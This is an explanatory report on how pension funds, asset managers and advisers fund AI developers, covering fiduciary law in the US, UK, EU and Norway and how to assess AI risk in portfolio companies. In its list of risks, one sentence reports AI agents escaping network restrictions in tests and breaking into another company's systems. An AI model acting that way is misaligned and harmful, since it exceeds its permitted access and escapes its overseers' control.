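# Investors, Financial Advisers and the Ethical and Safety Risks of AI Development

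## Investors, advisers and AI developers: who they are and how money connects them

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers are companies that build AI models. Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI are among the largest. The work costs so much that even very rich companies look for outside money. Google announced plans in 2026 to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Some of the money behind these sums comes from people saving for retirement, who may not know they are funding AI.

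Several kinds of institution stand between those savers and the developers. Asset owners are institutions that hold money for their members or for the public. Katelouzou (2024), in *The Unseen Others*, counts pension funds, insurance companies and investment trusts among them. Asset managers are firms that invest money for asset owners or individuals. Financial advisers recommend investments to clients, but usually neither hold the clients' money nor vote the clients' shares. Banks and other lenders also provide money, in return for interest.

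AI development carries risks ranging from biased hiring software to systems that people cannot control. Some investors hope to reduce these risks by using the rights they have over the companies they fund. Whether they can depends first on who holds those rights, which is often not the person whose money is invested.

### From a pension contribution to an AI developer

Suppose a hospital porter in the United States pays $400 a month into a public pension fund. (The figures here are invented.) The fund's trustees keep half of its money in listed companies, whose shares anyone can buy on a stock exchange, so $200 of the contribution goes into shares. The trustees have hired an asset manager to copy an index, a published list of companies with a weight for each. Alphabet, Google's parent company, makes up 5% of the index, so $10 a month goes into Alphabet shares.

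The porter made almost none of these decisions. The trustees chose the mix of investments, picked the manager and agreed the mandate, the contract that sets out what the manager may do. The manager had to hold Alphabet, because an index mandate obliges it to hold whatever the index provider includes. The manager does usually control the votes that come with the shares. Alphabet's directors and executives decide how much to spend on AI and when a model is ready for release.

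The manager buys the shares from another investor, so the $10 goes to that investor and not to Alphabet. A company receives money from investors only when it sells new shares or borrows, which a large listed company may rarely do.

*Institutional Investor Engagement and Stewardship* (2026), by de Oliveira, De La Cruz and Tank of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, points out that the mandate, the contract between an asset owner and its manager, often settles or leaves open how votes are handled. If the contract is vague about whether the manager must vote on every resolution, or raise a particular issue with companies, the manager has more discretion. The client then has to rely more on the manager's fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act loyally and with care for the person whose money it manages. Asset owners who want more say can ask for pass-through voting, in which the manager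 lets its clients direct the votes attached to their portion of a fund.

Managers now hold much of this discretion. According to de Oliveira and colleagues, they held 65% of listed shares in the United States and 59% in the United Kingdom in 2024, and the 20 largest firms had increased their share of all managed assets from 32% to 38% in a decade. Katelouzou (2026), in *Who Are Institutional Investors Really Stewards For?*, describes the result as a chain of delegation in which savers bear companies' gains and losses but are several steps removed from the rights attached to the shares.

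The chain is shorter for Railpen, which looks after the pensions of British railway workers and does much of its own investing. Railpen's *Achieving effective AI governance* explains that the organisation cares about how AI affects companies generally because it owns a share of nearly the whole economy and will do so for decades. An ordinary stock-picker would not have this reason to take an interest in AI.

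Individual retirement accounts nominally give savers more choice. Many American workers save through a 401(k), a workplace account in which the employee chooses from a menu of funds rather than individual companies, sometimes with a financial adviser's help. Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX merged with his AI developer, xAI, in February 2026 and listed its shares on 12 June. The exchange operator Nasdaq had changed its rules in May to admit some very large newly listed companies to its Nasdaq 100 index quickly, and SpaceX joined the index on 7 July, 25 days after listing. ABC News' *SpaceX joins the Nasdaq 100, clearing way for potential investment influx* (2026) called it all but certain that the shares would soon be in many 401(k) accounts, because those accounts often hold funds that track the index. An employee who chose such a fund years ago, perhaps on an adviser's recommendation,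 would thus acquire a stake in an AI developer without anyone involved having to assess how safely xAI works.

### What each kind of investment gives its holder

A share is partial ownership of a company. Shares differ from other investments in an AI developer in what holders can claim, whether they can vote, and how much information they receive.

| Investment | Claim on money | Vote | Information |
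|---|---|---|---|
| Listed share | A portion of any profit the board pays out, and of whatever remains after creditors if the company closes | Usually yes, on directors and on resolutions at the annual meeting | The public filings that everyone else can read |
| Bond or loan | Interest and repayment, ahead of shareholders | None, though the contract may impose conditions | Public filings, or what the contract promises |
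| Venture stake (shares in a private company) | Mostly a gain on a later sale or stock-market listing | By negotiation; sometimes a board seat or a veto | By negotiation |
| Index fund | The return on every company in the index, less a fee | None at the companies; the manager votes | Reports from the fund |

The table slightly overstates the influence that listed shares give investors. Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic all have more than one class of share, so an investor's portion of the votes can be much smaller than its portion of the money. A venture investor may have real influence with a small holding if the developer needs the cash, because the investor can set terms before paying. A lender also has the most influence before it hands over the money, because afterwards it can do little more than enforce the contract.

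Index funds held $26.7 trillion in 2024, out of $65 trillion in investment funds of all kinds, according to de Oliveira and colleagues. Their managers cannot sell a company that stays in the index, so they can put pressure on it only by talking to it and voting. To raise an informed concern, they also have to research the company specially, whereas active managers have already studied the companies they pick and can raise one at little extra cost.

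### Three routes to an AI developer

Some AI developers are part of large listed companies. Google's AI work is part of Alphabet, and Meta builds its models alongside Facebook and Instagram. Investors can buy shares in these companies, but not in the AI work alone. An investor who likes the advertising business but distrusts the AI research has to invest in both or neither, and the share price reflects both.

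Other developers are themselves listed on the stock market. Anthropic filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public) on 1 June 2026 and went public in November, in the largest IPO on record. It raised $81 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a US company that must by law balance shareholder returns against a stated public purpose. Its stated purpose is to develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Axios suggested before the listing that this status might lead some investors to value the shares at a discount.

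SpaceX also belongs in this group, with a reservation. It is somewhat like Alphabet, since its shareholders get rockets and a satellite internet service along with xAI's chatbot. But SpaceX turned to the stock market partly to fund Musk's AI ambitions, hoping to raise as much as $75 billion.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, remains private. It had seemed likely to list in 2026, and it filed confidential IPO papers within days of Anthropic (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). But by September its chief executive, Sam Altman, was calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). The latest timetable, dated 1 December, points to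 the first half of that year (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

Meanwhile, OpenAI is trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had wanted $30 billion at no less than $1.4 trillion, but it cut both targets when investors showed less interest than it expected. Investors are holding back money from a leading AI developer on a large scale, but Landymore attributes their hesitation to heavy losses and flat revenue, not to safety concerns.

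A pension fund that cannot buy OpenAI's shares may still be indirectly invested in the company. Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI, and nearly every broad index fund holds Microsoft. Axios expected most institutions to hold the big AI companies more or less as a group, without trying to pick the winner. If so, a developer will not attract much extra money from those institutions by taking more care than its rivals.

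### The risks, and whose they are

The ethical and safety risks of AI fall roughly into four groups:

- Harm to individuals' rights. In May 2025 a US federal court let a nationwide collective action go ahead against Workday, a maker of personnel software, over claims that its AI screening tools disadvantaged job applicants over 40.
- Misuse. People can use AI to spread disinformation during an election, a concern that an American trade union fund was already raising with companies in 2023.
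- Loss of control over AI systems. In 2026 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, got past network restrictions during tests at OpenAI and broke into another company's systems, with nobody directing the individual steps.
- Disruption of society. AI can displace workers across whole industries, faster than they can find other work.

Thomas Abrams of the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), a UN-supported investor network, describes the Workday case. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount the OpenAI incident. The union fund's concern appears in The Star's *'AI blowback' angst grips ESG fund managers*, an article about funds that select companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) grounds.

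Ethical and safety risks overlap but are worth distinguishing. An ethical risk is the chance that a company wrongs people by the way it builds or uses AI. It can arise even when the system works as designed, for example when hiring software reliably ranks older applicants lower. A safety risk is the chance that a system does serious damage because it fails, somebody abuses it, or people lose control of it. An agent that escapes its test environment is a safety problem even if it does no immediate harm. Mass unemployment is harder to classify. It would raise an ethical question about who is harmed by a technology that may be working as intended, and if it came fast enough, it could also threaten social stability.

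For an investor, the practical difference between these risks is how easily their costs can be estimated. Discrimination leads to lawsuits and settlements, so an analyst can at least guess the cost. Loss of control has almost no record to reason from. The social effects are also hard to quantify. BNP Paribas Asset Management asked the companies it invested in how many jobs they might cut because of tools like ChatGPT. Its analyst Crystal Geng told Bloomberg in 2023, in an article carried by The Star, that none had given a useful figure. Companies have had time to learn more since then, but analysts still depend on what companies are willing to estimate.

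The same event can also hurt different parties. SHARE's *Investor Briefing on Responsible AI* (2026), written for institutional investors, distinguishes risks to a single company, risks across sectors or countries, and effects on society and the environment. Workday's shareholders bear the loss if a court awards damages against the company. If AI-generated disinformation disrupts an election, it may harm the public without harming the company whose model produced it.

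Responsibility is split as well, between the developer that builds an AI model and the deployer that uses it in its products or operations. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) treats the developer as a manufacturer that should build in ethical safeguards from the earliest stage, and makes the deployer responsible for continuing oversight and audit. This division is sensible, but companies do not always fit it. Google both builds models and uses them in its own search engine. In the Workday case, Abrams notes, the court indicated that the supplier of an AI tool might be directly liable for discrimination, along with the employers who used it.

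A diversified pension fund owns shares in thousands of companies that deploy AI but only a handful that develop it. An investor who is good at asking a bank how it checks its lending software may be poorly equipped to ask Anthropic or Alphabet how it decides that a new model is safe to release.

### Investors' place in AI governance

The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarised a paper that named investors among nine kinds of actor able to improve how companies handle AI. Investors could raise concerns with management, vote, replace the board, sell their shares in protest or sue. The Star reported that by late 2023 the asset manager Fidelity International was talking to technology companies about a "kill switch" for systems that went badly wrong.

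Investors have received little attention in discussions of AI governance. According to the project page for the Oxford Internet Institute's *Shareholder AI activism*, shareholder activism over AI has so far received little attention in the literature. At the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held over two days in Geneva in 2026, Sparwasser Soroka and Abrams of the PRI noticed that investors, and even references to investment, were largely absent from the stage. The PRI exists to promote investors' involvement in such matters, so its staff would be likely to notice their absence, but who spoke at a conference is easy to observe. Investors "have priced speed, not risk", according to Rosenbacke and colleagues.

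*The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, reports the broadest consultation of investors. The organisers held six roundtables with 62 institutional investors from 12 countries in Europe, North America and Asia, and carried out 60 interviews. The investors discussed what they could realistically aim for, which actions were open to them, and what support they would need. The organisers started from the view that the field of AI governance currently pays little attention to investors, and they saw room for that to change.

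Most participants worked in stewardship teams, which use an investor's rights and influence to affect how companies are run. They therefore had a professional interest in the answer and were probably keener on the subject than the average fund manager. They also dealt mainly in listed shares. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers its conclusions relevant to other kinds of investment too, but stewardship teams usually work by voting and by meeting the boards of listed companies. Until OpenAI lists, most pension funds have no vote there and no meetings with its board.

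## What investors owe to clients and to others

Fiduciary duty has two parts, loyalty and care. Loyalty requires the manager to act for the client's benefit, not for its own or a third party's. Care, which American pension lawyers call prudence, requires the manager to research an investment, compare it with alternatives and monitor it afterwards. A trustee who puts pension money into her brother's AI start-up as a favour to him breaches the duty of loyalty, even if she researched it thoroughly and made a profit. If a trustee with no conflict of interest bought the same start-up on a stranger's tip, without researching it, she would breach only the duty of care.

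People who argue about how these duties apply to AI usually claim that investors may, must, or must not weigh AI safety. Much of the disagreement comes from the word "weigh", which can mean two things that fiduciary law treats very differently. An investor can treat safety as evidence about returns, for instance by valuing a developer lower because an accident would scare off its customers. The investor can also treat safety as a goal worth giving up some money for, even if no accident would ever affect the share price.

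### May, must and must not

A fiduciary may consider anything that affects the risk and return of an investment, and the safety of an AI developer's models sometimes affects both. Hardly anyone disputes the general rule, but opponents of applying it to AI safety suspect that managers will use it to hide political motives, because they can nearly always find a financial reason for a decision. That worry is fair, but it is a better reason to examine managers' records than to forbid them from considering safety.

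The claim that safety affects returns is more open to doubt, because some of the risks are hard to price and a cautious developer may lose customers to a faster rival. But a fiduciary needs only a reasonable belief that safety matters to the investment to be allowed to consider it. A fiduciary who does so may even conclude that the less careful company is the better investment.

An obligation to weigh safety needs a longer argument, and each premise has a serious objection:

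- *A careful fiduciary looks into any risk that a competent investor would find important.* Courts tend to judge competence by what other professionals do. If most managers ignore AI safety, a manager who ignores it looks competent.
- *For some AI investments, safety is such a risk.* Shareholders can lose only what they put in. If an accident did $1 trillion of damage and the developer was worth $200 billion, its shareholders would lose at most $200 billion, and other people would bear the rest.
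- *The fiduciary can learn enough about the risk to change a decision.* Outsiders see little of how developers test their models.

The premise about learning enough is weak for an index fund, which can use the knowledge only when it votes or talks to the company. It is much stronger for a venture investor, who can ask for test results before investing. So the obligation probably applies only to some investors.

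Some people argue that investors must not weigh AI safety, because a fiduciary must serve only the client's financial interests and concern for safety serves something else. One objection is that clients also have interests besides money. A hospital porter whose pension fund owns Alphabet will retire into a world that AI developers have helped to make, and a slightly larger pension may be poor compensation if that world is dangerous. Defenders of the argument reply that trustees can measure a pension in dollars but have no agreed way to measure members' wider welfare, and could justify almost any decision by appealing to it.

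The claim that concern for safety serves something other than returns is false when an analyst studies safety to estimate returns. The argument therefore supports a ban on sacrificing clients' money for safety without their consent, but not a ban on considering safety.

### American pension law

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs workplace pension plans in the American private sector, including most 401(k)s. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Labor's Proposed Regulation on Fiduciary Duties in Selecting Designated Investment* (2026) explains that fiduciaries under ERISA must act prudently and for the exclusive purpose of providing benefits to the people in the plan. In *Fifth Third Bancorp v. Dudenhoeffer* (2014), the US Supreme Court read "benefits" to mean financial benefits such as retirement income. This reading is the strongest legal support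 for the "must not" claim. ERISA does not cover public funds like the porter's, which are governed by state law.

The Labor Department, which enforces ERISA, has changed its position on ESG investing with each change of president. Its rule *Financial Factors in Selecting Plan Investments* (2020), from the first Trump administration, required fiduciaries to choose investments solely on financial considerations. The Biden administration declined to enforce that rule and replaced it with *Prudence and Loyalty in Selecting Plan Investments and Exercising Shareholder Rights* (2022). The Department argued that the 2020 rule had had a "chilling effect" on the appropriate use of ESG factors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Labor Guidance and Regulations on Selecting Private-Sector Pension Plan Investments* (2026). Roll Call's *Labor Department finds compromise in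 ESG investing rule* (2022) reported that the replacement let fiduciaries include the economic effects of ESG factors when analyzing risk and return if they reasonably judged those effects relevant.

On 23 November 2026 the Department proposed to tighten the rule again. Almazora (2026), in *DOL ESG rule proposal would bar tiebreakers for 401(k) fiduciaries*, sets out the changes. Fiduciaries would have to act solely in the interest of participants, and only to provide for their retirement income and financial benefits. The proposal would also end two permissions:

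- The tiebreaker test lets a fiduciary choose a fund for its wider benefits when it cannot separate that fund from an alternative on financial grounds.
- The participant preference provision lets an employer take workers' wishes into account when it builds the menu of funds, as long as the funds meet financial criteria.

The public has 60 days to comment, so the 2022 rule remains in effect for now. The Investment Company Institute, which represents asset managers, welcomed the proposal as "preserving neutrality". The shareholder advocacy group As You Sow objected. Its press release, *Proposed Labor Department ERISA Rule Puts Politics Ahead of Workers' Retirement Security* (2026), responds to the charge of playing politics by accusing the Department of the same thing.

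Savers would notice little change in the funds their plans offer. Almazora cites a survey in which about 5% of 401(k) plans offered an ESG fund in 2025, and those funds held less than 1% of plan assets on average. For AI developers, the more important change is that the Department would apply the loyalty standard to voting and to talks with companies, which index managers depend on. A manager could still ask Alphabet for stricter model testing on behalf of 401(k) savers, but would have to show how the testing protected the value of their shares and keep a record of that work.

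Retirement savers may also find it easier to invest in private companies. In March 2026 the Department proposed a safe harbor, a set of steps that would protect fiduciaries who follow them when choosing a plan's investments, including funds with private holdings. Such funds are one way a 401(k) could hold an unlisted developer like OpenAI. Groom Law Group's *DOL Unveils Comprehensive Safe Harbor for Alternative Investments* notes that the protection covers only the duty of prudence. The fiduciary must still choose investments solely to maximise risk-adjusted returns, net of fees.

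### *Spence v. American Airlines*

The leading test of loyalty in this area is a lawsuit about ESG investing in general. Bryan Spence, a pilot, sued American Airlines and its employee benefits committee in a federal court in Texas in 2023. He alleged that they let BlackRock, the world's largest investment manager, use the retirement plan's shares to pursue "socio-political outcomes rather than exclusively financial returns" (quoted in Willkie's *Spence v. American Airlines*, 2026). Spence did not sue BlackRock.

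Judge Reed O'Connor ruled in January 2025, after a trial without a jury, that the airline had breached its duty of loyalty by letting its own corporate interest in ESG, and BlackRock's, influence the management of the plan (Proskauer, *No Monetary Harm, No Foul*, 2025). But he found no breach of prudence, because the airline had followed prevailing industry practice.

O'Connor awarded the savers no money in his final judgment of 30 September 2025 because he concluded that Spence had not established any actual loss to the plan (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, *Spence v. American Airlines, Inc*, 2025). The federal appeals court above him requires proof that a breach caused a loss, and general criticism of ESG investing did not meet that requirement. He did impose a permanent injunction, with governance and transparency measures meant to keep non-financial aims out of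 the plan's management and voting, according to Ropes & Gray's *Final Judgment in Spence v. American Airlines* (2025).

On 10 February 2026, O'Connor refused to reconsider the judgment and awarded about $4.6 million in attorney's fees against the airline, according to the latest entry in Climate Litigation Database's *Spence v. American Airlines, Inc*. An employer can therefore owe millions for disloyalty to its workers even when no one can prove that they lost money.

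The district court's ruling does not bind other courts, and it did not concern managers' votes on AI. Employers may still conclude from it that a manager who campaigns publicly for AI safety is a legal risk to hire. Joshua Lichtenstein, a pensions lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told Bloomberg Government, in *American Airlines Judgment Leaves Room for More ESG 401(k) Suits*, that if liability depends on hiring a manager who has made ESG-aligned statements, that is "not a rare fact pattern". A manager who ignores AI safety like everyone else can cite industry practice as a defence, at least against a charge of imprudence.

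### Advisers, British trustees and the European Union

Outside ERISA, clients have more say. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 governs American firms that advise on or manage investments for a fee, for individual or institutional clients. In a 2019 interpretation, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, explained that these firms owe duties of care and loyalty, and that what those duties require depends on what the client has agreed to after full and fair disclosure. The firm cannot ask the client to waive the duties altogether. But a client can choose a portfolio that excludes AI developers, and the manager serves that client's best interest by following the instruction. When a firm manages ERISA money, it must satisfy ERISA as well.

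British pension trustees must follow both case law and regulation. In *Cowan v Scargill* (1984), trustees appointed by the miners' union opposed investing abroad or in industries that competed with coal. The judge, Sir Robert Megarry, ruled against them, holding that members' best interests normally mean their best financial interests. He allowed for rare exceptions, such as a fund whose members all held strict moral views about alcohol or armaments.

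In 2014 the Law Commission, an official body that reviews English law, turned the legal position into a practical test. Pension trustees should take account of any financially material factor, meaning one that a reasonable investor would find important to the value of an investment. They may act on a non-financial concern if they have good reason to think members share it and the decision does not risk significant financial harm to the fund. The test fits AI well enough, though it was not designed for it. Trustees could avoid an AI developer on moral grounds if a survey gave them good reason to think members shared the concern and the cost to the fund was small. Since 2019 most pension schemes have also had to publish a policy on financially material environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters.

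In the European Union, occupational pension funds must invest in members' best long-term interests, and a 2016 directive requires governments to let them consider the long-term effects of their investments on society and the environment. Separate rules require asset managers to take account of sustainability risks, which are environmental, social or governance events that could reduce an investment's value. Large managers must also report the main harms their investments do to other people and the environment, but this duty does not require them to reduce those harms. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping the requirement to report for the firm as a whole. The social matters in these rules include human rights and the treatment of employees. Biased hiring software fits easily into these categories, but an AI system that escapes human control does not obviously fit.

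| Law | Safety as evidence about returns | Safety as a goal in itself |
|---|---|---|
| ERISA, 2022 rule | Allowed, and prudence may require it | Only to choose between financially equal options |
| ERISA, November 2026 proposal | Allowed, and prudence may require it | Not allowed |
| Investment Advisers Act | Allowed, and care may require it | Allowed if the client agrees |
| UK trustee law | Required if financially material | Allowed if members probably agree and the fund risks no significant harm |
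| EU rules | Required for material sustainability risks | Pension funds may consider effects on society; large managers must report harms |

All of these systems let an investor consider safety as evidence about likely returns. They differ on whether an investor may accept lower returns for the sake of safety, and mainly on whether clients can authorise this.

### Duties to people outside the fund

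A pension fund trustee owes fiduciary duties only to the fund's members. A job applicant whom an AI tool wrongly rejects has no claim on a pension fund that owns shares in the tool's maker. Two sets of international standards are meant to fill this gap.

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, which governments last revised in 2023, follow the same approach and cover more subjects, including the environment and technology. Both distinguish between a company causing harm, contributing to it, and being directly linked to it through a business relationship. A small shareholder is usually only linked to the harm. If Alphabet's software violated people's rights, a fund with 0.5% of the shares would still have a responsibility to try to prevent or reduce the harm, because owning shares is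 a business relationship.

What the fund should then do depends on its leverage. In finance the word usually means borrowed money, but here it means the ability to change the conduct of whoever is doing the harm. The steps are roughly these:

1. The investor checks its holdings for harms to people and starts with the most severe, judged by how grave they are, how many people they affect and whether anyone can undo them.
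2. It uses what leverage it has, for example by meeting the board or voting against directors.
3. If that is too little, it tries to get more, perhaps by joining other investors, within the limits of antitrust law.
4. If it still cannot change anything, it considers selling, after asking whether a sale would make matters worse for the people affected.

Investors who hold thousands of companies cannot do this for all of them, but they can rank the companies by severity and leave most of the list alone. Lack of leverage is a harder problem for AI. The founders of Alphabet and Meta control the votes through special shares, so even a coalition of large funds may have little influence. Investors with little leverage still have the responsibility, but they may write to a company for years without result.

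Neither standard offers the remedies that trust law does. If a trustee misuses the fund, a member can go to court, recover the losses for the fund and sometimes have the trustee removed. The Guiding Principles are not a treaty and created no new legal duties, so a person harmed by AI cannot sue a shareholder for ignoring them. Under the OECD Guidelines, each participating government sets up a National Contact Point, which can hear complaints, offer mediation and publish its conclusions, but cannot award compensation. Norway's contact point, Norges kontaktpunkt for ansvarlig næringsliv, describes itself in *Innspill til utvalget etisk rammeverk SPU* (2026) as an independent expert body appointed by the authorities.

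In 2013, that contact point considered a complaint from campaigners about the Norwegian wealth fund's small stake in POSCO, a South Korean steelmaker whose planned works in India threatened to displace thousands of people. It concluded that the Guidelines apply to minority shareholders, and that the fund's manager had breached them by refusing to cooperate and by lacking an adequate human rights strategy. It could not order the manager to do anything. Public criticism may still put pressure on a state fund that depends on political support, but a private manager with less of a reputation to protect could probably ignore it.

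### Three cases

The claims and duties are easier to tell apart in particular cases. All the figures here are invented.

**A safety failure that will cut profit.** A pension fund owns $100 million of shares in a listed AI developer. Its analyst puts the chance of a serious accident at 2% a year and expects the shares to lose 30% of their value if one happens. The expected loss is 2% of $30 million, or $600,000 a year. The fund may act on this estimate under every system in the table, and a careful trustee probably should.

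But if preventing the accident would reduce the company's profits, and the fund's share of that reduction is $900,000 a year, a trustee who looks only at returns should prefer the risk. Treating safety as a financial factor favors precautions only when they cost less than the part of the accident's cost that shareholders would bear.

Suppose an AI developer releases a model that makes it much easier to defraud elderly people. The law does not hold the developer liable and its sales go up, so the harm falls only on outsiders and a financial analyst would find no loss to weigh. A trustee under ERISA would have trouble justifying any action unless the fraud was likely to bring lawsuits or regulation, or to damage the fund's other holdings enough to matter. British trustees could act if members shared the concern and the cost was low. A large asset manager in the EU might have to report the harm.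 Only the UN and OECD standards, which no court will enforce, give the investor a clear responsibility to use its leverage for the victims.

**A client who wants safety and accepts lower returns.** A doctor tells her financial adviser that she would give up half a percentage point of return a year to avoid companies that she considers reckless with AI. She may spend her own money as she likes. The adviser's job is to make sure that she understands the price, which on $200,000 is $1,000 in the first year and more as the lost returns compound. (The adviser has other duties when recommending investments, which come up later.)

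The answer changes if she makes the same request to her employer's pension fund, because her colleagues share the fund and have not agreed to earn less. A 401(k) lets each worker choose from a menu of funds, but the employer cannot add a cautious fund simply because some workers want one. Even the 2022 rule lets the employer consider workers' wishes only among funds that pass the financial test, and the Department now proposes to remove that permission. An American worker can therefore give up returns for AI safety more easily in an ordinary brokerage account than in a workplace pension.

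### Norway decides for its own money

A state that owns a fund can set the fund's duties in its instructions. Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, often called the Oil Fund, invests the country's petroleum wealth. It is worth about $2.1 trillion, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Norway Pension Giant's 'Ethical' Investment Policy Placed on Hold by Parliament*. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026) states that the fund's objective is the highest possible return at an acceptable level of risk, and that it must be a responsible investor within that aim.

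Until late 2025, an independent Council on Ethics (Etikkrådet) advised Norges Bank, the central bank that manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, on which companies to exclude. Parliament then paused ethical exclusions while a committee reviewed the system. Under the temporary rules, the Council still passes information about companies to the bank but no longer advises on exclusion, according to its annual report, *Årsmelding 2025*.

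The committee, led by former central bank governor Svein Gjedrem, delivered its report, *Responsible Financial Management* (NOU 2026: 11), on 15 October 2026. NHH Bulletin's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) describes two obligations that the committee wanted to balance. The fund should contribute to the welfare of present and future generations by investing well, and it should avoid companies that pose an unacceptable risk of contributing to serious breaches of ethical standards.

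Under the proposals, the Council would still identify such companies but would stop recommending what to do about them. Norges Bank would decide that, and would normally try to influence a company before excluding it. The committee would also let the fund invest in some makers of nuclear weapons, if they are based in allied countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers.

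*Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* (Tveitdal, 2026) reports that financial considerations could outweigh ethical ones in some cases. The committee argues that extensive exclusions could narrow the choices of Norway's oil fund and weaken its long-term returns. The Nordic Center for Sustainable Finance told Tveitdal that giving financial considerations this weight would in practice weaken the fund's climate requirements. The same reasoning could matter a great deal for AI, because an exception for financially costly exclusions would protect the biggest AI companies most. A fund that tracks the world's stock markets gives up far more by excluding Alphabet or Microsoft than by excluding a small coal company.

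Norwegians disagree about whether their oil fund should give up returns for ethical reasons. *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (News in English, Norway, 2026) reports two views. Hans Andreas Limi of the right-wing Progress Party said the fund exists to secure the welfare of children and grandchildren, not to conduct foreign policy. Fawzi Warsame, the leader of Labour's youth wing, replied in effect that responsibility and good returns are compatible. *Appell oljefondsmelding Til hvilken pris*, by the campaign group Norsk Folkehjelp, cites a poll in which 73% of Norwegians were willing for the fund to earn a little less in a good cause. The figure is only weak evidence of what people would pay for safer AI, because the group was campaigning about war and occupation and the respondents didn't have to give up any money.

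Before the committee reported, trade unions had pressed for international standards to guide the fund. The Norwegian Confederation of Trade Unions commissioned *Responsible Asset Management of Norway's "Oil Fund"* (Grova, 2026) to explain how the fund could invest in line with the UN and OECD standards. The government will consult on the committee's report and then make its own proposal. It has an authority that pension trustees lack, because it answers to voters for both the fund's returns and its ethics.

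## How to judge AI risk in a single company

Under all the laws described above, an investor may treat AI safety as evidence about returns. To do that, an analyst has to turn a worry about AI into a judgement about what a company is worth. The work goes in this order:

1. Establish whether the company builds AI, uses it, or both.
2. List the harms its AI could cause.
3. Trace how each harm would come back to the company as lost cash.
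4. Judge how far the company's safeguards reduce the danger.
5. Change the price the investor will pay for the shares, or the number it will hold.

Anyone who has valued a chemical company would recognise these steps. With AI, the third and fourth are the hard ones, because courts have decided few cases about AI accidents so far and outsiders see little of the safeguards.

### The company's role and the harms it could cause

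Railpen, the British railway pension manager, starts by sorting companies into three levels of "AI significance". A company's significance is low if it uses off-the-shelf AI in one or a few supporting functions, like a hotel chain whose marketing team drafts emails with a chatbot. It is medium if the company customises the tools a little and uses them in several such functions. It is high if the company develops AI, customises it heavily, builds it into its core business or uses it in any high-risk process, such as moving large sums of money.

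A single high-risk use of AI is enough to put a company in the high-risk category, so a hospital group that buys one AI diagnostic tool ranks alongside Alphabet. This is a reasonable way to decide which companies to look at first, but it doesn't help much in valuing Alphabet, because every AI developer falls into the same category.

Railpen then describes ten kinds of risk, including biased decisions, cyberattacks, copyright claims and heavy water use. It covers only the short and medium term because, it says, AI's long-term capabilities are virtually unknown. An analyst who follows the list will therefore cover most of the risks at a bank, but will miss the loss of control over AI systems, which may be the worst risk at an AI developer.

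In *The Social Dimensions of Responsible AI Deployment* (2026), the French asset manager Amundi looks for harms along the whole AI supply chain, from the minerals in computer chips to the data centres that run finished models. The chain includes the people who label training data, some of whom earn less than $2 an hour. Amundi thinks most of the social risk in a typical portfolio is in companies that deploy AI, because they use it in ordinary hiring, lending and customer service.

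### How harm becomes a cost

A harm lowers a company's value only if it costs the company money. Fines are the easiest of these costs to look up. Italy's privacy regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 over its use of personal data, and Hungary's fined a bank almost €700,000 for using AI to analyse callers' voices. Railpen cites both fines, but neither is big enough to worry shareholders in a large company.

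Lawsuits can cost much more. Anthropic settled authors' claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, as The Rio Times reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). Families have also brought a growing number of wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged people to kill themselves. An analyst can estimate the cost of a lawsuit from settlements in similar cases, but there are few such settlements for deaths linked to chatbots.

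A company can also lose permission to operate, which can cost it more than a fine. Cruise, General Motors' self-driving taxi business, lost its California driverless permits and recalled 950 cars after one of them ran over a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding the taxis in December 2024.

Governments have delayed AI models too. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release, citing national security. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI then limited the first version of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, and released it to the public on 9 July. A developer loses sales during a delay but must still pay for its computers.

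Insurance premiums may rise after an accident, but insurers have so little history that their prices are a poor guide to the risk.

The stock market's reaction can be bigger than all of these. Alphabet's shares fell 9% in one day in 2023, wiping out about $100 billion of market value, after its chatbot Bard got a fact wrong. The mistake hurt nobody, but investors seem to have read it as a sign that Google was behind its rivals. Share prices respond to what an event suggests about future profit, which may have little to do with how much harm the event did.

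### Judging the safeguards

Railpen's four pillars are governance, strategy, risk management and reporting, which it divides into eight indicators. Governance covers who oversees AI, who manages it and what policies the company has. Under strategy, Railpen looks for evidence that the company has worked out how AI affects its business model. Risk management means finding the risks, acting on them and listening to the people affected. For reporting, a company should report each year on what it does and disclose incidents promptly. Companies in the high group also need a director with AI expertise, a dedicated budget and audits of how they handle AI risk.

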